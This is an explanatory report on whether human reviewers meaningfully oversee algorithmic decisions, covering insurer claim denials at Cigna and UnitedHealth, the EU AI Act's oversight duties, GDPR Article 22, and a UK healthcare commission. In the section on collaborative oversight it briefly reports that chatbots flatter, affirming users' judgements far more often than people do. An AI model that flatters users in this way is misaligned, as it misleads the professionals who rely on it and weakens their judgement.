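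Deciding whether someone still needs daily therapy takes clinical judgement, so many states require an insurer's own doctor, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

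Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), used a list of tests and procedures that showed which illnesses Cigna would cover each one for. An algorithm compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial. Former employees said medical directors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

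Internal documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

Cigna found the system worthwhile because it could deny claims that could have cost more to review properly than the denials saved. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added it. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor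 looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said it simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including some for unneeded or harmful care. If its list of codes were always right, opening a patient's file would change no decisions, but the codes leave out much of what a doctor would want to know. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received didn't even include the patient's gender.

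Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's mistake shows that a reviewer can open the file and still review it badly.

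Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, but doctors who approved them in batches could have caught almost none of the errors. Automation bias is a poor explanation for this, since these doctors had little chance to look for contrary evidence.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. A system that automatically approves claims with the correct codes can still deny the other claims in bulk.

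A congressional committee later asked Cigna for documents. Patients also sued in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, according to The Hospitalist. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Cigna was still fighting that case in September 2026. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

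### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, applies to patients who are still receiving care. It estimates how long someone who has left hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients. The patients in the dispute belong to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. If the insurer stops paying during a stay, they must pay for the remaining care themselves or go without it.

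UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's process. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They use nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay should continue. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot deny them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

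Even if that description is accurate, the forecast could influence who loses coverage. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool predicts a stay of 15 days for one and 30 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews near those dates, the first patient faces a possible denial two weeks earlier. The doctor might judge the case carefully without ever seeing the forecast, but the forecast would still have affected which case reached the doctor. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and federal rules require periodic assessments anyway.

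### What the lawsuit alleges and what has been established

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits it did not cover the services he received after the denial.

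The suit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. It also alleges that patients who won an appeal were immediately denied again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) repeats these allegations without finding that they are true. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed has to assume that the allegations are true.

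UnitedHealth Group denies all of these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Its description of the tool, as recorded by the court, has become more detailed. The 2025 opinion states that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", which may be shorthand for denying that it used the tool to refuse coverage. The 2026 memorandum describes several uses and says coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorisation reviews in May 2023.

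Internal documents support parts of the plaintiffs' account. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement for a patient leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's denial rate for prior authorisation of post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. The timing suggests a link, but the report does not show that nH Predict caused the rise.

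A higher denial rate does not prove that decisions got worse. Minutes about a different UnitedHealth model record faster reviews and more denials during testing, and attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that explanation was right, the model had improved the reviews, but outsiders would need the patients' files to check it.

Second-hand evidence also suggests that staff were under pressure to follow the algorithm. Potter cites reporting by the news outlet STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average across many patients, but a coordinator who approved a longer stay for one patient would still have needed shorter stays for others to meet it.

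In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The court must therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, a narrower question than whether the denials were medically right. A ruling for either side might not show how often the tool was wrong.

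In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code. The magistrate judge deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

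As of September 2026, the court had still not ruled on what the tool did or certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. On 1 September it let UnitedHealth change its answer, over the plaintiffs' objection that the company had waited too long to raise a new defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The latest major filing Georgetown Law lists is a scheduling order of 18 September.

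### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which news reports and social media posts often describe as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. The figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, which the complaint puts at about 0.2% of the total, according to Potter. On those figures, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials and win about 1.8 of them, and nobody would know whether the other 998 were right.

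The 0.2% appeal rate may not apply to these patients either. PBS News Hour reported the same rate for 49 million denials by insurers in 2021, which suggests the complaint's figure came from a different insurance market. Federal inspectors found much higher appeal rates for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage. The first three columns of figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

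| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Nursing facility denials look far worse than the others in the fourth column, but only slightly worse in the last. Of every 1,000 nursing facility denials, patients or their doctors appealed 180 and won 171. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were wrong. The figure would be 99% if all 820 unappealed denials were also wrong, and the appeals data alone cannot narrow that range.

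As with the Australian reviews, the people who appeal may not be typical of everyone affected. A reversal may also reflect new evidence that the first reviewer never saw. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to keep cases from reaching an independent reviewer, because losing there would lower the plan's public quality rating.

A better method is to have independent experts read the files from a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The federal health department's inspector general did this for one week of decisions in 2019 by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample covered many kinds of care, so it cannot give an error rate for nH Predict, but a court or regulator could order the same kind of review for that tool.

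### What the law requires of the reviewer

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed in 2024, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states have since passed their own laws, and Medicare has rules for private plans.

| Rule and starting date | What it requires | Minimum time per case | Reporting or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
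| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A doctor or other competent licensed professional decides after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation | None | Regulators can inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | Software may not make a denial, even in part | None | The insurance commissioner can audit the software's use |
| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | Software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not replace the clinician's role | None | Insurers report quarterly on whether software was used in denials |
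| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually, using independent judgement | None | No special reporting on algorithms |
| Medicare Advantage rules, January 2024 | A professional with relevant expertise reviews each denial, which must take account of the patient's history and doctor's notes | None | Insurers publish overall approval and denial rates |

Of the five rules, California's comes closest to requiring an independent reading of the record, because the reviewer has to consider the patient's history. A doctor who approves 50 denials in 10 seconds could not meet that requirement. Arizona's law forbids a medical director to rely solely on a recommendation from another source, but a violation would be hard to prove if the doctor had glanced at one extra fact. None of the five rules requires reviewers to record their own opinion before seeing the software's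 recommendation.

A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could easily evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. Regulators would learn more from logs of which records the doctor opened and how often the doctor disagreed with the algorithm. Cigna already counted each doctor's denials every month, so this kind of record-keeping is feasible.

State laws also leave out many patients. They generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A patient like Lokken therefore depends mainly on Medicare's own rules. In February 2024 guidance, the agency that runs Medicare said an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict would comply with this guidance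 if the company's account is accurate, but not if the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

Regulators will struggle to distinguish real review from routine sign-off using the data they now collect. Insurers do not yet have to report prior authorisation denials by type of service. KFF reports that Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect these figures and expects to require them from 2027. The figures would show where denials are rising, but not whether the doctors had read the files.

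### Medicare's own trial of AI review

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began testing it with AI in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. If providers do not request approval in advance, Medicare has their claims reviewed before it pays.

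Technology companies run the reviews. Their software can help approve a request, but Medicare has promised that a licensed clinician will make any decision to refuse one. The promise does not include a minimum time for the clinician's review. A provider can correct a refused request and submit it again.

Under the WISeR pilot, Medicare pays each company a share of the money that its reviews save, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. A company can therefore earn more by refusing more requests, and it also hires or contracts the clinicians who are supposed to catch its software's mistakes. The quality measures could offset this incentive if wrongful refusals cost a company more than it gained from them. Six months into the pilot, KFF's summary of prior authorisation gave no denial or reversal figures for it. Savings alone will not show whether the pilot works, because wrongful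 refusals also save money.

### What it costs a reviewer to disagree

Cigna's medical directors had the training to judge a claim and, at least formally, the authority to approve it. But a doctor who denied 60,000 claims in a month at 1.2 seconds each would have spent 20 hours on them. Spending five minutes on just one file in every 100 would have added 50 hours. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who took the time to read files would have worked much longer and looked less productive.

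Insurers have legitimate reasons to control spending. Doctors and hospitals often earn more by doing more, and Congress created Medicare's private plans partly to contain costs. But the insurer keeps the savings from a wrongful denial while the patient bears the harm, so a reviewer who is paid and assessed by the insurer needs some protection from pressure to deny care. According to the Senate report, CVS found in testing that a model built to maximise approvals threatened its profits. It later put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the company would have lost too much in savings.

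Reviewers would still face pressure to deny care without the algorithm. At Humana, another large insurer, the denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the high cost of such care and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The Senate investigators had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Part of the rise may have come from the end of looser pandemic rules.

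Insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing facility denials, which suggests they respond to the risk that upholding a denial will lead to an independent review and a lower quality rating. But some of those appeals must have contained new evidence, and the patients who appealed may have had unusually good cases. A regulator could test how much the incentive matters by sending a random sample of unappealed denials to independent reviewers and counting the errors against the insurer's rating.

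## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

American insurance rules specify who must make a decision, while the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the software. A company that sells a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

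### What the maker of a system must provide

High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The annex also covers software that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits or health services. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk, and software that reads mammograms would normally qualify.

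The duty might not apply to some of the tools in the earlier cases if they were used in Europe. The annex covers AI that health insurers use to assess risk and set prices, but it does not mention refusing claims, so software like Cigna's might fall outside it. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Australian home-care tool combines written rules with equations that the department fitted to data, so lawyers could argue for or against excluding it.

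The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to make effective oversight possible while the system is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it). For example, a provider of mammography software could make it hide its marks until the radiologist has examined the image, or could instruct clinics to test their readers regularly.

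Article 14 also lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The earlier cases suggest that some of these are hard to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence from earlier cases |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Only six of 48 participants mentioned that the heart-sound AI had become less reliable |
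| Remain aware of automation bias | In Skitka's follow-up experiment, warning people about it did not significantly reduce errors of omission |
| Interpret the output correctly | Allegheny's tool gave hotline staff a score without the records behind it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Allegheny's staff could reject a score, but Australia's assessors cannot change a funding level |
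| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | A nurse with a stop button in another room could do little if a machine dislodged a breathing tube |

The provider has to make these things possible, but nobody has to show that overseers do them. The gap is widest for automation bias, since a radiologist can know about it and still miss a tumour that the AI left unmarked. The power to override is more concrete, because a system that gave reviewers no way to reject a result would plainly fail Article 14.

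A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the true figure could be much closer to 40%. The second check also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject almost 10%.

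EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These authorities are likely to be among the main users of the technology, and a false match can lead them to detain someone, so the exemption could remove the second check where people most need it.

### What the organisation using it must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system in the annex makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

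Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what reviewers need. They address competence and authority directly, and they address information by requiring that overseers be able to interpret the output. They do not mention time. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough minutes per case, but a hospital could read it as a training course and a telephone helpline. The articles also do not mention incentives, so a deployer could give a reviewer full authority to disagree and then rank staff, as Cigna did, by how quickly they clear cases.

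The rules on records are also incomplete. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs might show what the system recommended but not what the reviewer decided or what later happened to the patient, in which case nobody could calculate a catch rate from them. Some errors take longer than six months to surface. Doctors in the Swedish screening trial had to wait up to two years to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed.

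### When the duties begin and how anyone would check them

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act and changed when the duties take effect. They will apply to systems in the annex from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could sell mammography software in early 2028 and avoid the duty for as long as it did not significantly change the design. Many AI products change often enough that this exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

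The amendment also softened the training duty. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too heavy for smaller firms. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Lawmakers cited the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards are meant to turn general duties into requirements that a company can build to and an inspector can check. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, a minimum time per case or a test that reviewers must pass. An inspector could confirm that an override button exists and that staff have certificates without knowing whether the staff catch errors.

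No harmonised European standard yet gives regulators a way to measure effective oversight. The amended Act provides for the European Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could fill the gap. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but national guidance does not bind regulators elsewhere. The EDPS checklist comes closest to a measure by suggesting that organisations track detections and overrides, although they can count only the errors that somebody eventually finds.

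### When a score already counts as the decision

An older protection, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while the AI Act covers high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects |
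| Who must comply | The system's provider and deployer | The organisation responsible for the personal data |
| Main requirement | Design and staffing that let people oversee the system | No such decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
| What the affected person gets | Notice that the deployer is using the system, for those in the annex | Where the basis is contract or consent, a right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision |

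The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a token reviewer. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, Article 22 applies, but if an employee clicks to confirm the refusal, the bank can argue that it does not. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance they finalised in 2018. They consider human involvement meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

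The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, claimed the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's final step counted, the agency would escape Article 22, and the applicant could not get an explanation from a lender that did not know how the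 agency had calculated the score.

The law can therefore treat software as having made a decision that a person signs. Cigna's batch denials would be hard to defend under this test. So would the Australian arrangement, because a delegate who cannot change the funding level depends completely on the algorithm. However, a law authorises that process, and Article 22 allows for such authorisation. Allegheny's hotline staff relied on the algorithm much less, since they treated families with similar scores very differently.

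The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and the rate of agreement is a poor guide. A radiologist who examines every image carefully may agree with an excellent AI 98% of the time. A clerk can reach the same rate without opening a file, but only the radiologist has made the decisions. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of what each of them looked at.

The EU may also change Article 22 of the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation after lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act amendments.

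### Green's argument against requiring oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well.

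Green's first objection is that people cannot provide the oversight required of them. In the experiments Green cites, people are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and at telling its good advice from its bad advice. When they override it, they often make the results worse. Explanations of the algorithm's advice do not reliably help, and can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

Green also objects that the requirement lends legitimacy to tools that agencies should not use. When a policy requires human oversight, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer every criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores as long as they did not determine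 the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. The court thus treated the judge's discretion as a reason to permit a tool that neither the judge nor Loomis could examine.

Later evidence only partly supports the first objection. Physicians followed planted errors and British mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed, but the Allegheny staff compensated for many faulty scores. The claim that people cannot do the job is too strong. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that nobody should count on oversight in a particular workplace without evidence that it works there.

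Green's alternative puts that burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

This would help with errors that no individual reviewer can see. In a public review of the American care-management algorithm, for example, someone might have asked why it predicted cost instead of illness. Public review would help less with faults that appear only once a tool is in use, such as the one in Allegheny. Approval can also become a formality, especially if the agency hires the experts who write the justification.

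The AI Act contains a weaker version of Green's idea. Before using most systems in the annex, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee the system. The assessment does not have to include evidence that the oversight works, and the public does not approve it.

### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also move blame onto someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, responsibility falls on the operator as the nearest person, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

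One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on the panel.

Toro-Tobon's complaint that a clinician in the loop takes on the developer's responsibility is a medical version of this worry. British lawyers use "liability sink" for someone who absorbs legal responsibility for harm that others helped to cause. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) gives arguments for and against holding supervisors liable. If the law relies on them to stop harmful decisions, it seems to follow that they should be liable when they supervise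 negligently. But it may be unfair to hold them liable for all the harm that medical AI causes, partly because they cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions.

The two positions are compatible if liability depends on what the reviewer could realistically have done. A doctor who ignores a patient's obvious breathlessness because the software recommends discharge has been negligent, but one who relies on a summary from which an agent has silently dropped a penicillin allergy may not have been. Cigna's medical directors are a harder case because they had almost no time per claim but knowingly signed without opening the files, so some of the blame they received was deserved.

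### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people improve decisions. Defenders of human review can reply that it serves other purposes, and that a person facing a life-changing decision may be owed a human review even if such reviews don't improve decisions on average.

One purpose of human oversight is accountability. Someone who has lost a benefit can demand reasons from an official, and a tribunal can question that official under oath, which it can't usefully do with a regression equation. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not be the reviewer. The agency head who bought the software often had more control over the outcome than the clerk who confirmed it, and holding the head responsible would avoid the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on someone who had little control.

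A stronger reason for human oversight is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. An algorithm uses only the facts its designers anticipated, but a human reviewer can consider an objection they did not foresee, such as a husband's explanation that his wife's illness will leave her unable to walk within months. The GDPR reflects this by pairing human intervention with the right to contest. Such review can happen after the decision and only on request, so it takes less work than checking every case. Like Australia's appeals, however, it helps only those who ask.

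The appeal to dignity has a long history in Europe. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing judgments of human behaviour on automated profiles of someone's personality. Under the dignity argument, a government that lets a formula decide someone's case fails to treat them as a person with reasons and a history of their own, even if the formula is right. An official who signs a file without reading it fails them in the same way. This may be worse than open automation, because the signature falsely implies that somebody considered the case.

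In the hypothetical case of a system that errs 5% of the time, review added 8.5 wrong decisions per 1,000. Someone who defends that review on grounds of dignity has to explain why it is worth the extra errors, and the answer may depend on the decision. Many people would accept a few more errors in exchange for a hearing before they lost custody of a child, but far fewer women would accept a greater chance of a missed tumour to have a human read the scan.

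### Oversight as work that people do together

Article 14 focuses on one person overseeing one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people, including those professionals who use AI have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks cites Pakarinen and Huising's finding that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through interaction with others. If so, good oversight will take more than training a reviewer once and putting them in front of a screen.

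Banks worries that AI will reduce those interactions. A professional who gets a confident score or a fluent paragraph from an AI has less reason to ask a colleague. Chatbots also tend to flatter. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. A doctor who gets used to flattery may become less willing to hear criticism from a nurse.

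Some of the earlier cases fit this account. Allegheny's staff discussed difficult reports with each other, Swedish radiologists could refer a scan to a meeting of two colleagues, and the Nevada nurse's patient got different treatment because a doctor overheard an argument. These cases don't test the account, because none of the studies compared reviewers who could consult colleagues with reviewers who couldn't. Colleagues can also talk each other into the same mistake.

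A hospital could apply Banks's argument by, for example, setting aside time for staff to discuss cases where they disagreed with the software. Developers could attend and learn what their system keeps missing. Banks considers this collaboration necessary because reviewers working alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias.

### Where no specialist is available

All these proposals assume that a qualified reviewer is available, which isn't true everywhere. Software that finds malaria parasites in blood samples is most useful in a clinic without a microscopist, and a rule that a microscopist must confirm each result would make it useless there. Critics of mandatory review argue that in such places the state should take over much of the oversight by testing and certifying the software before anyone uses it.

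This objection has force because the software should be compared with the care patients would get without it. A city hospital can turn to a specialist, but the alternative in a remote clinic may be a guess or a three-day journey, so software that makes a fair number of mistakes could still leave patients there better off. Requiring specialist review would protect them from the software's errors, but it would also deny them a diagnosis.

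But certification cannot replace everything a local reviewer does. A test in the capital will not reveal that one clinic's microscope is out of focus. Some useful checks also don't require a specialist. If the software clears a child who is feverish and confused, a health worker who cannot read a blood slide can still notice the symptoms and arrange transport to a hospital. Article 26 allows this kind of review because it requires competence without specifying a profession.

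### What the United Kingdom's commission recommended

The AI Act does not apply to British hospitals as such, and the UK has been developing its own approach. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) considered accountability and clinical practice as well as devices, and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

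The commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Patient Safety Learning reports a strong consensus that AI should support professionals rather than take full responsibility for clinical decisions. Patients expected a clinician to check the AI's work, and professionals warned of over-reliance on AI. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops in which 78 members of the public treated accuracy as the top priority and human oversight as a critical condition. Accuracy and oversight conflict whenever reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, and the people who run the health service will have to decide which takes priority.

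Many of the recommendations concern the organisations around the reviewer. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after launch. The commission also wants a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a product, and a way for patients to get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. These proposals answer part of Elish's concern, but a contract between two organisations does not by itself protect a doctor whom a patient sues.

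The commission also recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices in use. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, reports that regulators would be able to trace which version of a product a hospital was running. That would help investigators link a run of missed diagnoses to a software update. Hospitals would still have to monitor clinicians' decisions separately.

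ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a human in the loop can become a superficial form of governance, in which someone is nominally responsible for a decision the system has already settled. It recommends protecting human judgement through limits on what AI may do and requirements for evidence.

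The commission's proposal for staged authorisation would give hospitals a chance to collect such evidence. New AI models would first operate under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real use. During the supervised period, hospitals could measure how often clinicians correct the model's mistakes and how often they reject its correct advice, before anyone relies on their review to keep patients safe.

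## What the cases share and which remedies have been tested

The table compares the main cases in which reviewers faced real or planted recommendations. It leaves out the hospital grading scale and the EU's AI Act, because nobody has yet measured review under either.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | Time | Power to change the result | Independent information | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
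| Swedish breast screening | Mammogram, AI risk score and some AI marks | Not timed (assumed 72 seconds a scan) | Yes | The image | 29% more cancers found, catch rate unknown |
| British mammogram experiment | Mammogram and AI marks | Limit unknown (readers took 25–34 seconds) | Yes | The image | Found 39% of cancers the AI missed, against 71% without AI |
| Mammograms with planted errors | Mammogram and a suggested category | Unknown | Yes | The image | Corrected 20–46% of wrong suggestions |
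| Physicians in Pakistan | Written case and a chatbot's advice | 75 minutes for six cases | Yes | The case and reference sources | Top diagnosis right in 76% of cases, against 91% when all the advice was sound |
| Heart sounds | Graphs and a one-word label | Unknown | Yes | The recording | Right 58% of the time when the AI was always wrong (guessing gives 50%) |
| Care management | Risk score, records and claims | Unknown | Yes, within limited places | Knowledge of their own patients | Black share of places 19.2%, against 18.3% by random choice |
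| Allegheny hotline | Risk score | 25–35 minutes a call | Yes, sometimes with written reasons | The call and county records | Investigated about 77% of reports that should have had a flag, whether or not it appeared |
| Australian home care | Assessment answers and a funding level | Assessor up to hours, delegate unknown | No | Assessor's visit or phone call | No errors in the rule corrected, number of errors unknown |
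| Cigna | Batches of claims marked for denial | 1.2 seconds a claim | On paper | None used | Unknown |
| UnitedHealth | Patient's file, according to the company | Unknown | Yes, according to the company | Disputed | Unknown |

### Which differences match success

The Swedish radiologists and the Allegheny hotline staff had the most encouraging results. Both groups could reject the system's output and had evidence to check it against. Review had little chance of working where either was missing. Australian delegates cannot correct the rule, and Cigna's doctors signed without opening a file.

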